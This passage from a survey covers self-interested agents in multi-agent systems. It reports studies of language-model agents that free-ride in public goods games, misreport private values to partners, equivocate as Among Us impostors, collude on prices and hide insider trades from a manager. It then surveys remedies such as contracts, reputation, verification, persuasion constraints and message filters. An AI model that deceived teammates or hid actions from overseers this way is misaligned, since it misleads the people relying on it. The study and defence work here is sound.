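| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
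| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. In a typical explanation, o1-mini set itself the goal of maximising its own payoff and noted that contributing nothing would achieve this in a group without sanctions.

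The comparison does not isolate reasoning as the cause, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the others in more than the length of their reasoning. The closest thing to a controlled test is varying the reasoning effort of o3-mini, whose average contributions rose with effort. At high effort, two thirds of its contributions were at least 15 tokens and 30 per cent were 5 or fewer. That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run, whereas the others are averages of five.

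The models also faced different incentives because they chose different groups. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B joined the group with rewards and punishments at least 97 per cent of the time, while o1-mini did so 28 per cent of the time. A model can recover what it contributes if other members reward it, and this was among Llama-3.3-70B's stated reasons for contributing. High contributions therefore do not show that a model ignored its own payoff.

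The newer models in the study by Shi and colleagues contributed less than o1-mini had in the earlier game. Averaged over ten rounds, GPT-5.2 gave about 6 per cent of its tokens, Llama-4-Maverick 15 per cent and Claude-Opus-4.6 24 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for o1-mini. The two studies differ too much to establish a trend. Shi and colleagues told the agents to maximise their own payout and gave them no way to reward or punish each other. Those changes could explain why Llama-4-Maverick contributed so much less than the 94 per cent that Llama-3.3-70B had given.

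### Private information and unattractive work

In the relay task in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, one agent misreported cell values to its partner, so it more closely resembles the informed sender in the earlier sections. The paper's general description of this risk includes omitting, distorting and inventing details. It also notes that coordination can appear successful while the partner is acting on a manipulated report.

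For example, suppose two cells are worth 2 and 1, and the partner chooses first. If the informed agent tells the truth, it gets the cell worth 1. If it swaps the two values in its report, it gets the cell worth 2. The total is 3 in both cases, so a designer who looked only at the joint result would not notice the lie. Changing each value by one unit is enough to reverse the order of the cells.

The same study examined whether agents avoid necessary but unattractive work. Three agents had five rounds to claim the three steps of a project, which could succeed only if all three were claimed. The steps differed in how much reward they offered for the time required. The agents spoke in turn, and each could claim one step or pass. Their instructions gave them an energetic, reward-seeking personality and included a reminder, in differing forms, to consider the interests of the whole system. *Emergent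 Risks* describes agents that chose the easy steps and left the unattractive ones to others when resources were tight. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each agent wants the work done but prefers that another agent do it.

The study reports that warnings and instructions to behave fairly often failed to stop agents from using exploitative strategies that were still rewarded and that nothing in the environment prevented. One of its experiments shows how hard such effects are to measure. Three agents sold identical goods for ten rounds and could send one another non-binding messages. The researchers treated prices that stayed high or kept rising as a sign of collusion. This pattern appeared in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also recommended valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient, reward-seeking personality. Even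 the difference between none and three would arise by chance about one time in six if the personality had no effect.

Another experiment suggests that instructions to be selfish do not always produce pure self-interest. Three agents, A, B and C, shared a processor that was cheap for only 20 hours. Each needed it for six hours and later for another four. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A moved C ahead of B. It sometimes described this as forming an alliance, which would serve its own interest. In other cases it said that its profit would be the same either way but that the move would destabilise its competitors. An attacker would have a reason to prefer that move, but an agent trained only on its own reward would not.

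When using this option was free, A and C tended to finish both stages and B could not. This was clearly bad for B but not clearly bad for the group, because if the agents had kept to the original order, their first stages would have used 18 of the cheap hours and none could have afforded the second stage at the higher price.

### Hidden roles

In some games, the experimenter assigns one agent the job of deceiving the rest. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with Llama 3.2 agents. Each game had four to eight players, most of them crewmates, who won by completing tasks or voting out all the impostors. The impostors won by killing crewmates until the two sides were equal in number. When an agent found a body or called a meeting, the survivors discussed their suspicions for three rounds, then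 voted on whom to eject.

Impostors rarely told outright lies. When they deceived others, they mostly equivocated, making vague or hedged statements that they could later deny having meant. Nearly everything the agents said was meant to direct what others did next, such as a proposal to check a particular room. Impostors made slightly more factual claims than crewmates, often to deny an accusation or explain where they had been. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the vagueness reflects a conflict between the model's training to be factual and its task.

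Vague statements can leave a false belief uncorrected without creating one, so some of this behaviour is closer to withholding information than to deception under the working definition. Checking only for false statements would miss most of it.

Deception became more common under social pressure but had no reliable connection with winning. It may still have helped. An impostor under suspicion is more likely both to deceive and to lose, so a comparison across games could hide a benefit. The amount of talk also barely predicted the outcome, but crews did better when their discussions led to ejections.

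These results are better evidence of how a model deceives than of whether a private incentive would lead it to deceive. An impostor is an attacker rather than a self-interested agent, because it wins when the crew loses.

### Prompted and trained incentives

Agents in several of these experiments were explicitly told to pursue their own payoff, so their behaviour may show obedience as much as an inclination to free-ride or mislead. The free-riding by o1-mini is harder to explain this way, because that model had no stated goal. But public goods games are common in textbooks, and a model may recognise the game and give the textbook answer. Agents in groups whose contributions declined were 32 percentage points more likely to refer to the Nash equilibrium than agents in groups that became more cooperative. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the payoffs and rewrote the game as a story for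 o1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, and the difference between the two models largely remained. The models are therefore less likely to have been responding simply to familiar wording, though a model could still recognise the game beneath the story.

Payoff tables also make the agent's interest unusually clear. In most practical work, an agent would have to infer what benefits it, and a lie could have consequences that no table lists. Shi and colleagues advise against using their figures to estimate how often deployed systems deceive. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and behaviour varied so much between models and games that the results are a poor basis for predicting how the newer models behave.

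*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of instructions from that of training more directly, in an experiment on insider trading. The experiment kept the task fixed and varied the system prompt, from one that emphasised ethical conduct to one that emphasised results above almost everything else. Teams of three agents could trade on confidential information and then hide this from their manager, who was outside the team. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, reduced deceptive reports from 62 to 32 per cent of runs across all prompts and conditions. An agent's response to a private incentive therefore depends on its earlier training as well as its prompt.

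None of these experiments included the closest counterpart to the self-interested robot, which would be a language model trained on its own payoff among teammates trained on the team reward.

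## Changing the reward, the message or the listener

A self-interested agent free-rides or misleads its teammates when doing so raises its own reward, its messages carry no penalty and its listeners act on them. A designer who controls every agent's training can remove the conflict by weighting the team reward above the threshold. But *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that self-interested parties may refuse a common objective. Training on a common objective also does not scale easily to large populations. The alternatives are to change the rewards agents give one another, the penalty for sending a message, or how listeners treat messages.

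### Paying a teammate to contribute

In the six-player public goods game, a player loses 2 coins by contributing and each of the other five gains 2. If five players contribute, each could offer the sixth half a coin to contribute too. If the sixth accepts, it ends up with 14.5 coins instead of 14, and each of the others ends up with 11.5 instead of 10.

No single teammate would gain by making the whole payment, because it would spend more than 2 coins on a contribution worth 2 to it. In general, contributing costs a player c(1 − f/n) and brings each teammate cf/n, so a lone payer profits only if f exceeds n/2. With f = 2, at least three teammates have to share the payment, and each would rather leave it to the others, so the payment becomes a public good itself. Cooperative agents don't have this problem, because a transfer within the team leaves the team reward unchanged.

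Letting agents give each other reward does not work well by itself. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, note that voluntary gifts cannot change a game's equilibria, because a self-interested agent gains nothing by rewarding a teammate that has already contributed. Yang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of learning. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes, but a standard algorithm compares rewards within one episode and so counts only the giver's loss.

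Their solution is to train the payments separately from the actions. Each agent has an incentive function, a network that decides how much to pay each teammate after seeing what it did. The agents play an episode, and the recipients update their policies using their own rewards plus the payments. They then play again with the new policies. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to increase

(own return in the second episode) − α × (payments made in the first),

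where α sets how heavily the payments count. To find the direction of the adjustment, the algorithm multiplies two effects: how a payment changed the recipient's parameters, and how those parameters change the payer's return. The self-interested robot in the coverage task learned its messages from a gradient that ran through its teammates' actions. This gradient runs through their learning.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which one agent must pull a lever, losing 1, before another can leave through a door and earn 10. If both agents learn only from their own rewards, neither earns a positive reward, but agents with incentive functions consistently reached the best outcome. Yang and colleagues also prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, assuming exact gradients. In Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody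 cleans a river, agents with incentive functions found a nearly optimal division of labour.

The Cleanup result is weaker evidence than it looks. *D3C* (2020), a paper on a competing method, reports that an ordinary learning algorithm also did well on the restricted version of the game that Yang and colleagues used, although Yang and colleagues had found that a similar baseline failed. *D3C* also objects that each payer needs access to every other agent's policies and returns. Yang and colleagues partly avoid this by letting a payer model its teammates from what it observes, but the payer must then observe or estimate their rewards.

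### Binding contracts

A contract avoids the problem with gifts because the agents agree on the transfers before they act. Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a rule that transfers reward between agents based on their actions. Any agent can veto the rule. If all accept it, each agent can still choose any action, but the transfers happen automatically.

In the six-player game, a contract could require anyone who withholds to pay a fine of 3 coins, split equally among the other five. Withholding would then gain a player 2 coins but lose them 3, whatever the others do, so all six would contribute and nobody would pay the fine. Self-interested players would sign, because each gets 12 coins with the contract and 4 without it.

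A lone self-interested agent among five cooperative ones would refuse the contract, because its teammates contribute anyway and it gets 14 coins without the contract but 12 with it. The others would have to pay it more than 2 coins to sign. Christoffersen and colleagues allow such payments, and prove that with a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if every agent's policy remains a best response in every state, which rules out empty threats.

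The theorem allows an unfair division, because the proposer can keep the whole improvement and leave the others no better off than if they had refused. If the self-interested agent proposed the contract, it could demand up to 72 − 50 = 22 coins and leave each teammate with the 10 it would have had anyway. Teammates trained only on the team reward would accept even less than 10, because the total is 72 however the agents divide it.

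The proof also assumes that every agent observes the full state and that anyone who departs from the agreed behaviour can be identified. Holmstrom's theorem on teams shows why the second assumption matters, since total output alone does not reveal who shirked. In a simulation, the contract is part of the reward function, so enforcement is automatic, but agents with different owners would need an institution to collect the payments.

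Christoffersen and colleagues report that, in games such as Cleanup, training with contracts achieved a total reward close to or above that of a single controller choosing everyone's actions. No method could beat a fully trained controller, so where contracts did better, the controller had presumably made less progress in the same amount of training.

Contracts can cover messages as well as work. In the contested-cell example, the lie raises the sender's reward by 0.72 and lowers its teammate's by 0.8. Both would benefit if the teammate transferred 0.75 to the sender in return for a truthful report. The transfer has to depend on whether the report was true, so someone must be able to check that afterwards.

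### Payments that adjust to the rewards

An incentive large enough to change agents' behaviour may be too small if the game's rewards grow. Altmann and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. In an earlier method, agents exchange tokens of fixed value, which must be worth at least 1 in this game. If all the rewards become ten times as large, the dilemma is the same but the tokens must be worth at least 10.

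Altmann and colleagues base the transfer on differences in reward instead. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds the lowest reply it received to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own. When only one agent defects, it reports 0 and the cooperator replies −3, which swaps their rewards. Cooperating is then better for each agent whatever the other does, and multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change this.

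The researchers tested the method with two, four and twelve agents while changing the scale of the rewards during training. The agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. With Yang and colleagues' method, agents kept cooperating through the changes in a four-agent game but cooperated much less in the other games. When rewards were constant, fixed tokens did slightly better in the twelve-agent harvesting game, so the first method's main advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a new token value when rewards change.

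This remedy relies on honest messages. A neighbour whose average reward is −3 could claim that it was −13, which would add 10 to its own adjusted reward and take 10 from the agent it was replying to, whether that agent had cooperated or defected. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies can cause unjustified penalties. They assume that agents follow the protocol, but an agent that learned its replies from its own adjusted reward would have a direct incentive to lie. A defector can also avoid a penalty by not reporting its reward, although Altmann and colleagues argue that it gains no lasting advantage, because it also gives up the benefits of the exchange.

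### Reputation and norms

Reputation lets an agent's past behaviour affect how strangers treat it, without any payments. Orzan and colleagues added it to their two-player public goods games, played within a pool of ten agents. Each agent had a good or bad reputation, visible to its partner. An agent earned a good reputation by contributing when its partner's reputation was good or withholding when it was bad. The opposite choices earned it a bad reputation. When f was below 1, so that contributing wasted coins, reputations did not change.

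Anastassacos and colleagues had earlier found that reputation alone did not lead learning agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They had to add either an intrinsic reward, which an agent generates for itself, or agents that always followed the norm. Orzan and colleagues, however, found that reputation alone produced stable cooperation at f = 1.5 when agents knew f exactly and stored a separate value for each situation. They suggest that cooperation was easier to reach because the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection were closer together than in the earlier game.

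Reputation also helped, though less, when deep Q-learning agents saw f with heavy noise (a standard deviation of 2). The table shows how often they contributed. The last column is calculated as if the four games were equally common, with each contribution adding 4(f − 1) coins to the pair's total. Its highest possible value is 3.0.

| Added to the noisy game | f = 0.5 | f = 1.0 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 | Coins added per agent |
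|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 12% | 16% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Reputation | 22% | 25% | 33% | 65% | 1.7 |
| Intrinsic reward | 31% | 36% | 45% | 78% | 2.0 |
| Reputation and intrinsic reward | 30% | 37% | 49% | 83% | 2.2 |
| Reputation, half the pool fixed norm-followers | 34% | 57% | 64% | 83% | 2.2 |
| Reputation, 90% fixed norm-followers | 45% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement from reputation alone came at f = 3.5, where contributing is already in each agent's own interest, so reputation mostly corrected mistakes caused by the noise. In the actual dilemma, at f = 1.5, agents still withheld two thirds of the time. Fixed norm-followers had a much larger effect there, but they also encouraged wasteful contributions at f = 0.5.

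The intrinsic reward changes the agent's objective. It gives 90 per cent of the weight to what the agent would earn by playing against a copy of itself and 10 per cent to what it actually earns. Contributing a coin therefore changes the objective by

0.1(f/2 − 1) + 0.9(f − 1) = 0.95f − 1,

which is positive whenever f is above about 1.05. An agent with this objective is no longer purely self-interested, and a designer able to impose it could mix in the team reward instead.

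A reputation system doesn't change the agent's objective, but it needs a record-keeper. In these experiments, the rule for updating reputations used the true value of f, which the agents could not see. In a real team, a record-keeper that misread f would lower agents' reputations for sensible choices. To track honesty, the record-keeper would similarly need to know what the sender knew when it sent the message.

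### Making false messages expensive

Cheap talk is often unreliable because a false message carries no greater penalty than a true one. Penalizing messages helps only if the penalty is larger for lies. The sender from the earlier example earns 1 whenever a listener enters a room. A flat penalty of 0.5 for saying "good" would not separate true reports from false ones, because the sender would still gain 0.5 from either. A penalty above 1 would stop it from saying "good" even when the room was good.

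Suppose instead that each report must include a sensor recording. Supplying one reduces the sender's reward by 0.1 if the room is good, and faking one reduces it by 1.2 if the room is bad. Overall, the sender then gains 0.9 from a true report and loses 0.2 from a false one, so it tells the truth, but it gives up 0.1 for every good room it reports. If faking a recording reduced the reward only slightly, the recordings would stop working as evidence.

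Checking reports can have the same effect. Suppose the listener inspects a fraction v of the rooms reported as good before entering, and a sender caught lying loses F. A lie earns 1 − v − vF on average, so it stops paying when

v > 1/(1 + F).

With a penalty of 4, the listener needs to check just over one report in five. With no penalty it would have to check every report, which would make the messages pointless. Only reports of "good" need checking, since this sender has no reason to call a good room bad.

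Checks catch false statements but do not force a sender to speak. A sender can still do worse by staying silent if the listener knows that the sender has information it could prove. Suppose a room has between 1 and 5 uncovered cells, and the sender wants the listener to make the highest possible estimate. A sender that has seen 5 proves it. The listener then knows that silence means 4 or fewer, so a sender that has seen 4 prefers to prove that too, and the same reasoning continues down to 1. The argument fails if the sender might know nothing, or if the listener is part of a frozen team that does not draw conclusions from silence.

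### Committing to a signalling rule

A sender can also become credible by committing to a rule for its messages before it learns the facts. Economists call the study of such rules Bayesian persuasion, after work by Kamenica and Gentzkow. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set out the standard model in *Sequential Information Design*. The sender announces how likely it is to send each message in each situation, then observes the situation and follows the rule. The listener uses the announced rule to update its belief after the message, then takes the action that is best for itself.

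In the standard example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5. If the prosecutor could say anything after seeing the evidence, it would always say the defendant was guilty, so the judge would ignore the claim and acquit everyone. If the prosecutor had to reveal the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants.

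Now suppose that the prosecutor commits to an investigation that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant and does so with probability 3/7 for an innocent one. The report is "guilty" with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and half of those defendants are guilty. This is just enough for the judge, who convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though only 30 per cent are guilty and everyone knows it.

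The judge is right to act on the reports, but gains nothing from them. Acquitting everyone would be correct 70 per cent of the time. Following the reports is also correct 70 per cent of the time, since the judge convicts all the guilty defendants (30 per cent of the total) but acquits only 40 of the 70 per cent who are innocent. Commitment makes the reports credible because it stops the prosecutor from calling every defendant guilty. But the prosecutor chooses the reporting rule, and makes it only accurate enough for the judge to act on the reports.

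Wu and colleagues express the limit on the sender as a condition called persuasiveness. Let μ(ω) be the probability of situation ω, π(a | ω) the probability that the sender recommends action a in that situation, and u(ω, a) the listener's payoff. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σ_ω μ(ω) π(a | ω) [u(ω, a) − u(ω, a′)] ≥ 0.

Following a recommendation must therefore be at least as good for the listener as any other action. If a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge and a wrong one 0, the left-hand side for "convict" is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3/7 = 0, so the prosecutor cannot recommend conviction any more often and still have the judge follow the recommendation.

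The self-interested sender in the room example could do the same by committing to lie about a quarter of the bad rooms, the most its listener will tolerate. The listener would then gain nothing on average. How much the listener benefits from commitment depends on how closely the agents' interests match. The scout robot with a small known bias would commit to exact reports, which are also best for its teammate.

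### Learning a persuasive rule

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained senders without requiring them to announce a rule. They added two things to ordinary learning. One passes the gradient through the listener's policy to the sender's messages, much as in the coverage experiment. The other penalises the sender during training if the listener would do better by responding as though it had received a different message. Such messages break a version of the persuasiveness condition, which economists also call an obedience constraint.

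In one test, Lin and colleagues used a game in which a professor recommends students to an employer. A third of the students are strong. The employer earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor earns 1 for every hire. The table gives the three outcomes they work out for the game and the training methods that reached them.

| Professor's rule | Professor's average payoff | Employer's average payoff | Training methods that reached it |
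|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative letters, so no hires | 0 | 0 | Policy gradient, with or without the gradient through the listener |
| Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 | DIAL, which trains the sender on the listener's error |
| Recommends every strong student and almost half the weak ones | Almost 2/3 | Slightly above 0 | Either policy gradient with the obedience constraint |

In this one-step game, adding the constraint took the sender from communicating nothing to persuading the listener. The gradient through the listener added little here but was essential in a second test, where a sender guided a moving listener around a small grid. The sender wanted the listener to reach a red apple, the listener wanted a green one, and only the sender knew where the apples were.

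The joint payoff in the recommendation game is 2/3 under both honest and persuasive letters, because hiring a weak student adds 1 to the professor's payoff and subtracts 1 from the employer's. The team reward is therefore the same even though the persuasive professor takes nearly all of the benefit.

The designer has to add an obedience constraint, since self-interest alone does not produce one. Calculating it requires the listener's policy and an estimate of the listener's returns. The professor benefits from the constraint because the letters became useless without it, but a sender facing a frozen team has no such reason to accept it.

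Lin and colleagues also tried requiring the messages to improve the listener's payoff by a minimum amount. Up to a point, raising this minimum or the penalty for missing it made the sender more honest. A designer can thus shift some of the benefit of communication from the sender to the listener. The listener may also be able to bargain for a larger share. An employer that cares about future rounds could refuse to hire anyone until the letters became more informative, even though each recommendation was worth following on its own.

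### Filtering what listeners hear

If the designer cannot change the sender, the listeners have to protect themselves. The cooperative robots in the coverage task recovered most of their losses by retraining, but a deployed team may not be able to retrain. A filter instead estimates which messages to trust while the team is working.

Mitchell and colleagues built a filter that estimates whether each sender is truthful and sets how much weight a listener gives its messages. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty. The filter requires an attention-based network, which weights each incoming message separately, so it would not work with the original coverage robots, whose messages are summed. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* criticises this restriction and describes the filter's performance against deliberately designed attacks as unclear.

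A filter that sometimes distrusts honest senders loses information even when nobody lies. Suppose a filter rejects a fraction h of the messages from liars and a fraction a of those from honest senders. In the room example, where a fraction q of the senders are liars, the listener's average gain is

½[(1 − q)(1 − a) − 3q(1 − h)].

The table compares having no filter with having one that catches 80 per cent of liars and rejects 10 per cent of honest senders.

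| Liars among ten senders | Gain per message without a filter | Gain per message with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.225 |

When every sender is honest, the filter loses a tenth of the value of communication. It does more good than harm once more than 4 per cent of the senders are liars. If false reports did less harm to the listener, that threshold would be higher. The calculation also assumes that a rejected message is worth nothing to the listener, and a filter that only gave suspect messages less weight would lose less.

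### Training against hostile messages

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* trains its filter against an agent that has learned to send harmful messages. A detector picks out suspicious messages, and a second network, the reconstructor, tries to recover what an honest sender would have sent. During training, the designer tells the filter which messages the attacker has altered. The reconstructor is also trained to leave honest messages unchanged, which limits the damage when the detector flags one by mistake.

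The attack reduced the team's reward by 40 and 33 per cent in two versions of a hunting game, and the filter restored it nearly to its original level. In a traffic game, the share of successful runs on a simple road layout fell from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent under attack and rose to 96.4 per cent with the filter. On a harder layout, it fell from 94.9 to 88.8 per cent and rose to 93.2 per cent with the filter. The last improvement is uncertain, because the results varied by 7 or 8 percentage points either way over only five training runs.

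A filter trained against one attacker may not stop another. When the researchers froze the filter and let the attacker train again, the team's reward fell by about 30 per cent in one hunting game and 20 per cent in the other. So they trained a population of filters against a population of attackers. In each round, both sides add a new policy that does as well as possible against the opponent's current mixture of policies. This approximates an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in which the defender tries to maximise its worst-case result.

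The population of filters did only modestly better than a single filter when tested against a range of attackers. The team's reward in the hunting games rose from 40.7 to 41.8 in one version and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the other. Training many policies is also much more work than training one.

These attackers minimised the team's reward, whereas a self-interested agent ignores it. Preparing for the worst attack still offers some protection, because a self-interested sender choosing from the same messages cannot do more damage than the most harmful sender. But the attackers kept their original cooperative movements and changed only their messages. A self-interested robot can also compete for cells directly, so a defence trained on messages alone does not cover everything it might do. The defence may also make listeners distrust messages more than necessary, since many harmful messages would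 not benefit a self-interested sender.

### Changing partners

Some of these remedies depend on agents meeting again. In a 2026 benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language models, Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation based on repeated play weakens when partners vary. This fits the earlier calculation about reputation, in which a sender stayed honest to protect its influence over one listener. A sender that meets a different listener each time loses no future influence by lying, unless new listeners can see its record. A contract can work for a single encounter, but someone has to enforce it.
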